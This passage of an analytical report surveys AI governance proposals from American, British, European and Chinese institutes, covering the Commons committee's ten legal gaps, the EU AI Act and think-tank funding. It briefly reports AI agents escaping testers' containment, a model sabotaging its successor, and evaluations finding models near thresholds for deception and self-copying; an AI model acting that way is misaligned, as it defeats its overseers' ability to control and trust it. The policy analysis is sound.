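A company can train a better model in months, but a hospital takes much longer to rearrange its work. Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for this delay is the electric motor. Factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work around it. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. The essay cites a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

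In his talk, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products". Part of it is a gap between capability and reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't catch its own errors will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. The same agent would get nearly full marks on a benchmark made up of single steps.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

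Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to catastrophic risk. Many proposals from other institutes try to limit who has dangerous capabilities by controlling chips, licensing developers or withholding models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and doubt that it can last, because the knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. They also think it makes society more fragile. If everybody depends on a handful of approved models, one flaw can affect everybody at once, and the companies that own the models gain still more power.

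They propose instead to put defences where an attack would do its damage. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same to a model whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email provider is better placed to stop the attack because it can see that the same message went to 50,000 people with a link to a fake bank website. This kind of resilience includes ordinary cybersecurity, backup systems and stronger public institutions. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, including by collecting better evidence about how people use AI and how it fails.

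RAND's Michael Mazarr and the Institute for Progress also favour resilience, so the disagreement is over whether resilience would be enough. MIRI's objection, that some attacks take far fewer resources than any defence, is strongest for biological weapons. A city has far fewer chances to learn from epidemics than engineers have to improve an email filter after it fails. For such weapons, restricting access seems worth some loss of openness even if AI is otherwise quite normal.

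A review on the law site Jotwell notes that the essay's argument does not apply to laws against the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage. Legislators could therefore accept the essay's advice on superintelligence and still pass most of what AI Now wants.

### Testing the forecast against 2026

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, responds to some of the essay's new admirers. Interest in the essay had risen after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, which the guide calls strange because the thesis was never about whether a particular model would be good. The guide describes the thesis as a worldview that can seem almost tautological to people who hold it, as the belief in superintelligence can to its own adherents. This is candid, but it makes the thesis difficult to test. If a weak model doesn't confirm it, then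 by the same reasoning a strong one wouldn't refute it, and the evidence has to come from what happens outside the laboratory.

The international survey led by Bengio found no overall effect on employment by late 2025, which fits the view that change will be gradual reasonably well. But rapid growth can also start with a period of little visible change, so these data would count against an intelligence explosion only if they stayed flat for some years.

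The essay's account of slow adoption fits AI research much less well. Most of the delays it describes come from customers who hesitate, regulators who want trials and managers who have to reorganise a department. An AI company that uses its own model to write its own code avoids nearly all of them, because the inventor, the manufacturer and the first customer are in the same building. A mistake there usually wastes some computing time and puts no patient at risk. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic comes from the part of the economy where diffusion should be fastest. The estimate mostly concerns well-specified tasks, so the doubts about reliability raised in the essay could still be right, but it is no longer safe to infer slow progress in AI from slow adoption in hospitals.

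The essay also relies on familiar methods of control, such as monitoring, audits and giving a system no more access than it needs. The summer's break-ins resulted from neglect of basic cybersecurity, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. They also hoped that companies that release unsafe systems would suffer for it, as careless makers of self-driving cars did, but in 2026 much of the damage fell on others. The familiar methods also may not contain more capable agents.

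A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. It still reaches a similar policy, arguing that because AI is abnormal, the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Since opposite accounts of the technology can lead to the same advice against slowing down, a legislator who hears that advice still needs to ask which dangers it assumes.

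The Knight Institute has since published another attack on the opposite view. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on AGI treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone that dissolves human institutions. This fits the lazier forecasts, but the AI Futures Project at least included institutions in its scenario, in enough detail for readers to dispute how it portrayed them.

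### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial on the grounds that the larger a possible catastrophe, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. That November, on the sidelines of the British government's AI safety summit, then vice president Kamala Harris called the existential threats profound and also asked for action on the harms people were already suffering. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes her speech as an implicit counterpoint to a summit dominated by existential risk. The editorial's complaint resurfaced with the extinction warnings of 2026. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) writes that blindly believing those warnings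 means missing real risks such as economic or social upheaval.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets the claim out as an argument, so that readers can test each step. One version runs like this:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI.
2. If it does so, it distracts people from the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore it distracts them.

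The first step may reverse cause and effect. ChatGPT excited investors, and the resulting rush of development worried people about extinction. The second step doesn't necessarily follow, since a booming industry can attract more scrutiny of its present conduct. In another version of the argument, concern about existential risk makes technology executives prominent in the debate, and they may then push for self-regulation. The paper accepts that this could draw attention away from current harms. But companies also talk a good deal about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. And OpenAI's agreements restricting what people could say about the company covered every kind of harm, which would be surprising if the company were using extinction as a diversion.

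Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes a better argument for putting present harms first. It holds that people could intervene at several points on any route to extinction, and that work on tangible problems would help at those points even if extinction were not made a global priority. Keeping an agent out of a hospital's network today does presumably make worse intrusions less likely. But the overlap is limited, since rules on facial recognition, one of Noema's examples, would do very little about a model that sabotages its successor.

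Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers.

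Reading catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias. This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction drives out other worries. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

A finding of no effect is informative only if the study was large enough to detect one. If the three experiments were equal in size and split their participants evenly among the three kinds of headline, each group had about 1,200 people. A comparison between two such groups would detect a difference as small as 0.11 standard deviations about four times in five. The experiments therefore make a large immediate distraction very unlikely, though a slight one could have gone undetected.

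Hoes concluded, in comments published by the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The qualifier is needed because the participants read some headlines and answered questions, while a legislator may hear the same message for three years from lobbyists, donors and colleagues. More importantly, legislators can worry about a new risk without worrying less about others, but their time is limited. Suppose a committee plans to spend nine of its twelve hearing days in a year on discrimination, scams and jobs, then moves four of those nine to rogue agents after a frightening summer. Every member might be as worried about discrimination as before, and would say so in a survey, but the committee would now spend five days on present harms.

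*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says they do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. To test that, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and bills before and after an event that suddenly drew attention to extinction, such as the one-sentence statement of May 2023, and estimate what legislators would otherwise have done.

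American legislation gives only modest support to the claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from other harms. After three years of such warnings, state legislatures still concentrate on chatbots and automated decisions. The most serious recent threat to their laws was the 2025 moratorium, whose supporters mainly complained about a patchwork of rules. That complaint fits AI Now's suspicion of arguments from innovation better than it fits the claim about extinction. The Brookings proposal to limit federal standards to three severe risks is more worrying, particularly if Congress combined it with preemption. A law passed to prevent catastrophes could then take away states' power to act when benefits are wrongly stopped.

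## Proposals from British, European and Chinese institutes

American institutes can usually assume that their government has power over the companies they worry about, but British and European ones cannot. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and no developer in the European Union matches the American leaders. British and European institutes therefore worry about dependence on foreign companies as well as misuse and loss of control, and much of their advice is about gaining influence over technology made in other countries. China has strong developers of its own, and its institutes work more closely with them and with the state.

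### Britain's G20 presidency

*How the UK should push for safer AI*, a December 2026 article from Chatham House, a London foreign-affairs institute, urges the British government to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control over AI. It adds that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

The G20 includes both countries, so it is a better place to start than a declaration by willing countries alone. But it works by consensus and cannot bind its members, and President Trump has already rejected any international scheme to govern AI. If the incentives to race are as strong as RAND's modellers fear, a British chair can do little to change them. A narrower agreement seems more realistic, perhaps built on the incident warnings that Treasury Secretary Bessent wants the United States and China to exchange.

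The British government seems to hold similar views. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that his proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Incident reporting and safety checks would probably achieve more than human intervention, which is the easiest of the three to promise but only helps if somebody notices that an agent has gone wrong. OpenAI took months to notice many of its incidents.

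Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argues that an AI crisis could lead to significant international rules if governments have prepared for it. It recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties and modular agreements that governments could adopt quickly, and agreeing in advance on red lines for unacceptable risks. Under a modular agreement, for example, countries could accept a duty to report incidents without also accepting inspections of their data centres.

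RAND's exercises also prepare officials for the aftermath of a shock, but they are mostly meant for the American president's advisers. Chatham House is also concerned that other governments might be "locked out" of the order that follows a crisis. If Washington and Beijing wrote the rules in a week, countries with a draft ready would have a better chance of influencing them. The incidents of summer 2026, a mild test of the theory, led to hearings, bills and a voluntary accord, but no treaty. The shock may have been too small, or nobody may have had a suitable text ready.

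Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (September 2026) advises readers to take Anthropic's warnings seriously, but not to accept them as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating rivalry with Beijing. American critics also object to entrenching established companies, on behalf of start-ups. For Britain, the national interest is at stake too, because the established companies that a costly licence protects are American.

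Chatham House's publications differ on how much independence Britain and its neighbours can expect. In an interview, *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), the author Sebastian Mallaby calls for urgent regulation and explains why he thinks Europe will have to follow the American lead. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published a month later, encourages Britain to help middle powers cooperate. Both could be right, because a group of middle powers might agree on common tests and refuse to buy models that fail them, yet still be unable to stop anyone in California from training such a model.

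### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Britain's main asset is its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) cited AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows about fivefold in a year, and the newest models were well above the trend. The minister also listed AISI among the organisations that had reported incidents over the summer. Because testers had trouble containing agents too, any containment rules ought to cover testers.

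In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers nevertheless added a clause to their Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that month. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

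Parliament began its own inquiry on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a first session in which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left, and representatives of the companies then had to respond. The committee took four weeks to agree its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which appeared on 18 November and concludes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI is not a regulator and works through voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee that it will get access to a model before release, that it will be told of an incident, or that any action will follow when its assessment differs from the company's.

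The left-hand column below lists the committee's ten gaps, and the right-hand column illustrates the problem each one creates.

| What British law lacks | Resulting problem |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | A company and the government can draw opposite conclusions from one test |
| Statutory powers of access to models | Developers decide what AISI may test |
| Independent verification of safety claims | The public has to take a company's word |
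| Sufficient controls on training, containment and internal use | An agent can do damage before its developer sells it |
| Evidence of safety before release | Critics have to prove danger |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Officials may hear late, as Australia's did |
| Powers to restrict or halt a model | Ministers can only ask |
| Sufficient safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
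| Adequate liability and redress | Victims may bear their own losses |
| Sufficient protection for whistleblowers | Employees risk their careers by speaking |

The gaps depend on one another. A power to halt models would be likely to lead to arbitrary decisions if Parliament had not said which risks are unacceptable, and thresholds would be of little use if officials could not examine the models. The committee therefore wants the government to explain how old and new laws will fit together. It suggests five approaches may be needed: targeted legislation on known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

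The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting of these because it might stay useful longer than a detailed rule. British law already requires employers to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, without listing every dangerous machine. A similar duty on developers would cover failures that legislators had not foreseen. But courts can judge a factory owner against decades of accepted practice, and there is much less agreement about what a careful AI developer does. Early cases would be slow and unpredictable unless a regulator published guidance.

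The irreversible release of AI models is the hardest gap for Britain to close alone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is concerned that cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could become embedded in the British economy. Any safeguard has to work before release, when the model is still in another country. Parliament can claim authority over a foreign developer, as the new clause does, but a fine only threatens a company with customers, staff or property in Britain. The large American companies have these, and four of them sent representatives to the inquiry, but a laboratory that gives its model away online may have none.

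*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is drawn from both houses of Parliament, concentrates on harms such as sexualised deepfakes, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. The committee objects that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm. That principle is sound when the developer can be sued, but otherwise a British hospital or employer may be the only party a victim can take to court.

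The Commons committee makes an economic case for safety. It cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion annually, and argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It adds that Britain could sell testing services abroad. This is a natural argument for a country that will use far more frontier AI than it makes. But it assumes that safety is the main obstacle to trust, and good results on containment tests will not reassure workers who fear losing their jobs to AI.

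### Where the committee's ideas came from

British institutes had been proposing parts of this programme for years. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which studies extreme risks, wrote a guide for policymakers with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. On the guide's launch page, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggested red lines against using autonomous agents in critical infrastructure, such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent. It also asked the government to explore licensing, registration and liability. Two of the ten gaps, those on acceptable risk and liability, concern much the same problems.

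Around the time of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, pointed out that there was no agreed way to determine whether a model is "frontier". This is still a practical problem for the committee, because a power to inspect frontier models has to specify which models it covers. The institute also wanted a wide variety of systems kept in scope, because existing ones were already doing significant harm.

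These resemblances are weak evidence of influence, because liability and red lines were common ideas by 2026 and the committee could have taken them from many places. The committee has a more direct link to an American institute. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave evidence in the opening session, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). His concern about what companies do internally fits the committee's fourth gap, but none of the ten gaps concerns the speed of automated research, which is what he most wants governments to limit.

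Institutes also disagree about when to legislate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that there is no consensus on the most pressing risks or on how to evaluate future systems, so it is unclear what the law should require. The paper recommends giving existing sector regulators adequate resources and powers. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, also reports continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

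CETaS's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), however, argued that successful measures at home would leave Britain better placed to advocate them abroad. The G20 presidency strengthens this argument, because British diplomats will find it awkward to ask other countries for compulsory incident reports if Britain itself relies on voluntary ones. The committee has left the international part for later, and is now collecting evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A reporting duty and a power of access seem worth enacting before then, since they would supply some of the evidence that the Tony Blair Institute says is missing.

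### The Centre for Future Generations' plan for Europe

*AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), considers five possible futures instead of forecasting one. In Plateau, progress slows and AI spreads. In Big AI, a few companies pull far ahead. In Arms Race, rivalry between the United States and China dominates. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or credible evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate. In Takeoff, AI fully automates its own research.

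The group started with more than forty measures and scored each one for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in all five futures. Evaluators also chose their ten favourites. Twenty measures remained, grouped into three pillars.

| Pillar | Most urgent measures | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Build (competitiveness) | Unified capital markets; AI experts in government at near-industry pay; special zones for data centres | Agile research agencies; a single EU-wide company regime; taxes that can survive job losses |
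| Defend (digital sovereignty) | AI-powered cyber defence; research on making open models harder to misuse | A high-security data centre; more leverage in semiconductors; defences against AI-enabled manipulation; less dependence in energy and materials; a stronger role for European industry in AI supply chains |
| Lead (global governance) | Basic research on AI safety | Simpler digital regulation; partnerships with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India; the EU's code of practice as a global baseline; a "CERN for AI"; verification tools; AI for problems such as climate and health |

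Much of this is economic policy, because CFG thinks Europe needs money and computing power to protect its independence and influence others. Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its companies received 6 per cent of global venture capital for AI start-ups in 2023. Pension funds partly explain this. In 2022, EU pension funds held assets worth 32 per cent of GDP and put 0.018 per cent of those assets into venture capital, compared with 142 per cent and 1.9 per cent in the US. Relative to GDP, American pension funds therefore invested more than 450 times as much in venture capital.

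Some of the measures would serve safety directly. A government that pays close to industry salaries could hire people able to test models, whom CAISI and AISI also need. The CERN for AI, named after the European physics laboratory, would be a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier-scale models and study their safety. Europe could also act as a broker between the United States and China by offering verification tools, such as hardware tracking and tamper-evident logs. Plan A and MIRI's treaty both need such tools. However, China might not accept Europe as neutral, since the Netherlands already restricts sales of its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

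The Commons committee's main concern about open models is that nobody can recall them once they are released. CFG recognises the danger but wants research to make them safer, partly to reduce the pressure for restrictions. In its Plateau scenario, open models spread and Europe closes part of the gap in capabilities. For countries without a leading developer, a free foreign model can be both a security risk and a way to avoid depending on one American supplier.

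Choosing only measures that do well in every future can rule out some with a higher expected benefit. Suppose a limit on automated research would leave Europe 1 unit worse off in four of the futures but 100 units better off in Takeoff. If the five futures were equally likely, the expected gain would be about 19 units. A method that requires good results in every future would probably still reject the limit, since it does harm in four of the five. CFG says it prefers robust and feasible measures to ones that suit a single scenario or are politically difficult, and none of its twenty measures would cap training or slow automated research. They form a good plan for remaining prosperous and secure under uncertainty, but offer less protection against the worst case.

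CFG also says that governments should not adopt only some of the measures, because partial implementation "doesn't deliver partial results". That is discouraging, because CFG's scorecard lists the first measure, unified capital markets, as low on political feasibility and high on difficulty. The claim also seems too strong. A CERN for AI does need data centres, but better cyber defences would make a hospital safer even if the EU's 27 countries did not harmonise their insolvency laws.

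### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

Unlike Britain, the EU already has binding rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, but DeepSeek-V3 would still fall below the EU's. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk if their capabilities or reach are comparable.

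All developers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also:

- notify the Commission within two weeks;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

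In 2025, independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. The code fills in some details that the Act leaves vague. For instance, signatories agree to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, whereas SB 53 normally allows 15.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $2 billion is about $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

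The latest amendments came from the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025. They mainly postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, until December 2027 or later. They left the central duties for the most capable models in place. The EU has therefore delayed protection against some of the harms that AI Now and Parliament's human rights committee consider most urgent, while enforcing rules on dangers that are harder to observe.

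The Act is least clear about models that never go on sale. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and it is debatable how far they cover a new model that an American company uses only for its own research. A clear duty to report serious incidents during training and internal use would remove much of that doubt, at least for companies that also sell in Europe.

CFG wants to simplify the EU's digital rules while keeping their protections, and to promote the code of practice as a global safety baseline. These aims conflict somewhat. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed the code, which helps the second aim. But EU rules spread abroad because companies do not want to lose the European market, and CFG warns that this influence will shrink as Europe's share of the world economy falls. A company may also respond to a strict rule by releasing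 its models later in Europe. Mallaby's view that Europe will follow the United States may therefore prove right about limits on development, even if American companies adopt European reporting standards.

### Concordia AI and institutes close to the Chinese state

Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and connects Chinese specialists with foreign ones. In July 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute that also trains models. The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. It sets out how developers should identify risks, set thresholds, analyse and evaluate the risks, reduce them, and govern the whole process.

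The Chinese framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable danger. Below the yellow line, a developer may release a model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and beyond the red line it should suspend development or deployment. The Institute for Progress proposes only that a company "consider" a response at its thresholds, so the Chinese framework is stricter on paper, though both are voluntary.

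The framework's users judge how close a model is to a line by looking at where it operates, what might cause it to do harm, and whether it is capable of doing so. The UN's scientific panel found the same three elements in the Hugging Face break-in. The approach also suggests remedies, because a developer that cannot reliably change a model's goals can still cut off its access to the internet.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested recent models against the framework in a companion report the same month. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the lab could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models also reached the yellow zone for deception or copying themselves. These results are well over a year old, and the hacking result in particular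 would be unsafe to rely on after the summer of 2026.

The framework resembles Western companies' safety policies closely enough that Chinese and American specialists could probably discuss one another's thresholds. The institutions around it are different. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an influential source of AI policy research, is part of the industry ministry. It participates in the China AI Safety and Development Association along with Shanghai AI Laboratory and leading universities. Since 2025, this network has represented China abroad much as AISI represents Britain. Concordia AI is not a government body, but it too must work within limits the authorities set.

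A researcher at Chatham House can publicly call the prime minister's plan inadequate, but Chinese institutes rarely criticise national policy openly and have more influence through private advice and technical standards. Their silence about a policy is therefore weak evidence that they agree with it. If a state institute does warn about loss of control, officials are probably willing to hear it. The subject is acceptable in China, since the second version of the country's official *AI Safety Governance Framework* made preventing loss of control one of its principles in September 2025.

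It is harder to tell how much cooperation the Chinese government wants. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and an action plan that combined safety with wider access to technology for developing countries. Chinese officials also object to American export controls. Chinese and American specialists might therefore agree on a red line for rogue AI agents while their governments still disagreed sharply about chips, which any deal to slow development would have to address.

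Britain has less at stake in the dispute over chips, so it may find some of these conversations easier. When the foreign secretary visited Beijing in October 2024, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) called AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation between the two countries. AISI and a Chinese institute could begin by testing the same open-weight model separately and comparing their results. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and they would soon learn whether their red lines match.

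## How framing, funding and staff moves relate to what is recommended

An institute's advice may depend on its evidence, but also on its initial framing of AI, its donors, and where its staff hope to work next. Chinese institutes close to the state are an extreme case of this problem. Researchers have studied framing more systematically than funding, though mostly in manifestos, laws and bills.

### Three founding texts

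*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three outlooks on AI. It uses *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to represent people who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents "accelerationists", who want faster development, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of AI's present harms. The paper examines what future each text describes, whose interests and values it favours, how it portrays science and technology, and whether it presents the outcome as one people can still change.

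| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | AI destroys humanity | Stagnation and overregulation | Technology entrenches inequality |
| Hope | Survival, and benefits afterwards | Abundance through growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Who should act | Governments together | Entrepreneurs | Communities |
| Remedy | A global "off switch" | Free markets and fewer rules | Shared control, and refusal of harmful systems |

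Each text presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this deterministic and think it narrows the choices that governments consider. They would rather governments record what AI actually does, try rules on a small scale, revise them often, and give people harmed better ways to complain and get redress.

This criticism is only partly fair. "Disaster will follow unless governments act" is a conditional forecast, and most policy advice has the same form. Judging whether the forecast is right requires evidence about AI, which a comparison of manifestos cannot provide. The critics' own approach also relies on a forecast that AI will mostly fail in small, visible ways that regulators can learn from. The critics compare this with nuclear safety, where regulators learned from accidents, but admit that the comparison may not hold.

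The sample is also only three texts, which the researchers picked themselves, and one comes from an investor instead of an institute. Organisations tend to simplify in a manifesto and can give more detail elsewhere. MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, contains numerical thresholds and exceptions for medical AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they cannot explain how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that others interview the people involved.

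Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act. Groups differed in how they described the problems of AI, and they disagreed with lawmakers about how the technology's characteristics should affect the rules. But a company's response would look much the same whether it opposed a special law because it believed AI was an ordinary tool or called AI an ordinary tool because the law would be expensive.

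### Scoring policy documents by computer

Carvão and colleagues, working mainly at Harvard, built an instrument that can compare far more documents. They defined five policy goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They listed 31 items under these goals, such as export controls or testing before release. They interviewed 24 experts, 11 of them from universities or think tanks, and collected 91 laws and other official documents as models.

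The program cuts each document into overlapping 200-word passages. It converts the passages and the 31 items into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and finds the passage closest to each item. It uses these matches to score the document out of 100 for each goal.

The program gave 73 of the 91 documents their highest score for the goal under which the researchers had filed them. That is a good result but slightly circular, because the researchers had used the same documents to develop the scoring. They therefore ran the program on 883 documents from a Georgetown University database and found similar patterns.

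On average, the 20 documents filed under safety scored slightly higher for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3), partly because the researchers included cybersecurity under both goals. But the goals also overlap in real laws, which gives an institute some freedom in how it presents a proposal. It can recommend the same security standard to one legislator as protection against rogue agents and to another as protection against Chinese spies.

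The scores don't measure whether a document supports or opposes a policy. A bill that required licences for frontier models could score about the same as one that banned them, because both would cover the same subject. The program could therefore detect that an institute had begun to write more about national security after a defence agency gave it money, but not that the institute had changed its position on regulation. Carvão and colleagues also had to choose a weight for each item. Testing makes up 25 per cent of the safety score and whistleblower protection 10 per cent, and they publish these weights so that users can change them.

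They also asked commercial chatbots to score some of the documents. Gemini 3 Pro gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy, while their own program gave it about 50 and 39. The program may understate differences, because its method tends to push scores towards the middle. Even so, a legislator's assistant who uses a chatbot to sort policy papers may conclude that institutes' positions are more clearly separated than they are.

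### The briefing book's camps

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists booklet for policymakers, accompanied a wider report that the federation and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to publish in May 2026. The booklet, by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, sorts opinion into three camps and uses AI-assisted cyberattacks to illustrate how each would respond.

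| Camp | Belief about AI | Response to AI-assisted cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Today's systems have basic limits that will last | Little, since people overrate the danger |
| Normal technology | AI is powerful, but people and institutions remain the main actors | Spread better defences over the next couple of decades |
| Superintelligence | Systems may soon act beyond human control | A revolutionary approach to regulation |

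An institute's camp indicates reasonably well how urgent it thinks the problem is, but is a poor predictor of the rule it will propose. Among those who take superintelligence seriously, MIRI wants a ban, the AI Futures Project wants a slow approach, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wants deterrence. Sceptics such as the AI Now Institute and the American Enterprise Institute's James Pethokoukis are just as divided. An institute's trust in companies and officials seems to affect its proposals at least as much as its forecast does.

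The booklet also lists questions for officials to ask anyone who proposes a policy, including what evidence would change the person's mind and whether it would arrive in time to act. These are good questions to ask institutes on either side. A researcher who opposes audits might say that one serious accident that an audit would have caught would change their mind. If no evidence would, officials should probably give the position less weight as a judgement about AI.

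The federation recommends measures that it thinks make sense to all three camps, such as more expertise in government, better testing, and early-warning indicators tied to decisions. The booklet cites the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which FLI organised, as an example of the superintelligence camp. Although the federation worked with FLI, the booklet does not recommend a prohibition, which is FLI's main remedy.

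### RAND's donors

RAND's *How We're Funded* counts more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. Government bodies, universities and other non-profits sponsor much of RAND's research. By contrast, RAND started the work of its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI on its own initiative and pays for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND's technology work $34.5 million in five gifts between April 2023 and September 2025. The first was $5.5 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* lists $6 million in August 2024, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists $2.5 million in May 2025. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records the September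 2025 gift, $10 million over three years for Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend four of its five gifts. This gave it little control over individual studies, though a president who hopes for another gift may still consider what the donor would like. Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work on technology and security. It was therefore funding someone whose views it already knew, and some of the agreement between donor and institute must have existed before the money arrived.

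RAND's advice does not follow the donor's concerns very closely. Most of the gifts came from a programme on risks from advanced AI, but loss of control is only one of the five problems RAND identifies, and Jim Mitre also asked the armed forces to look for paths to a "wonder weapon". That request would suit RAND's government clients better than a foundation worried about AI risk, but it would also come naturally to an institute that has studied military strategy since the early Cold War, whoever was paying, and a list of donors is not enough to show which explanation is right.

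### Why some donors are easier to trace

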